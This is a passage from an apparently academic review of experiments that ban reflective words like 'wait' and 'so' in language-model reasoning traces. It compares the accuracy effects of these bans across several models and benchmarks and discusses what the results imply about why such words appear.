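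Wang and colleagues found that three smaller Qwen3 models, made by distillation, did lose accuracy, by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They attribute this to distillation, which may leave a model dependent on the form of the traces it imitated. Size could also explain the loss, because the distilled models have 4 to 14 billion parameters and the model that lost little or no accuracy has 32 billion. The model in which Kim and colleagues steered the surprise feature is both small and distilled, so its accuracy may depend more on conversational words than QwQ-32B's does.

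The ban also hurt performance on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost about 2 points on three benchmarks and 7 on a fourth, where its traces became 60% shorter. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival way to shorten traces, warns that banning all such words can disrupt reasoning.

The strongest evidence that the words matter comes from Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. For each token a model wrote, they estimated how much its internal state revealed about the correct answer. The estimate was mostly low and steady but jumped at between 0.5% and 5% of positions. The words most associated with these jumps included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Banning such words clearly lowered accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks, while banning the same number of other tokens made little difference.

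Part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues probably comes from the word lists. "So" and "therefore" introduce conclusions, and a model that can't write them may struggle to state what follows from what. This would damage a monologue as much as a debate. Qian and colleagues' result is good evidence that some connecting words are useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of those that make a trace sound like several people.

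They also added one of these words whenever the model finished with tokens left in its budget, which made it continue. This raised accuracy on two benchmarks at the same token budget, and on AIME 2024 once the budget was large enough. The useful-phrases account predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that a model does better when it keeps working.

### Checking without the usual words

On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid root and substituted its solution back into both equations under Wang and colleagues' ban. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times.

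Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied this more systematically. Their longer list of banned words adds "I" and "we", so it also removes the pronoun that Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign of collectivity. For comparison, they banned random words and words that were about as frequent as the markers. These are the results for a distilled model with 7 billion parameters:

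| Banned words | BigBench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Reflection markers | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| Random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| Equally frequent words | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |

Losing the markers did no more harm than losing ordinary words, and accuracy rose on three of the four benchmarks. BigBench Hard and MMLU-Pro, which the 2026 study also used, cover much more than mathematics. However, Yu and colleagues cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, which favours any change that shortens them. The accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model also fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME 2024, in line with the losses Wang and colleagues found in small distilled models on hard problems.

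A judge model found that the 7-billion-parameter model still reflected on its work in many responses under the ban. One response reads, "There must be a mistake in my understanding. Rereading the problem". The 2026 study's judge might well count that as a conflict of perspectives, so removing the usual words doesn't necessarily remove what the study calls conversation.

Yu and colleagues also asked the model to avoid the words and write formally. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, this removed the reflection from many responses that would have contained it, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.7%. The token ban left nearly all the reflection in place, and accuracy fell less, to 89.5%. Reflection may therefore help a little on these problems, although the formal style could have caused the larger drop.

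*Reflection Steering* (2026) reduces activity associated with reflection inside the model. Across six combinations of model and task, this shortened reasoning by an average of 16.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B used 21.8% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy. This is only weak evidence for the by-product account, because the model still wrote most of its usual reasoning and may have dropped only redundant checks.

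The same paper warns that reflective and non-reflective passages also differ in content, position and length, so a direction meant to capture reflection can easily capture useful reasoning too. The same problem could affect Kim and colleagues' steering towards surprise.

For QwQ-32B, the useful-phrases account looks unlikely if the useful phrases are words like "wait" and "but". It remains possible if the model has substitutes that work equally well. Word bans can't distinguish the represented-roles account from the by-product account, because accuracy should hold under both.

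Evidence from inside models doesn't yet settle the question either. Kou and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues, who found that reflection after a first answer mostly confirms it. They also cite Boppana and colleagues, who found that changes of mind in the text occur where probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) detect a shift in the model's belief. This suggests that some "waits" mark real changes of mind, but the text could just record a change that has already happened, with or without an exchange between roles.
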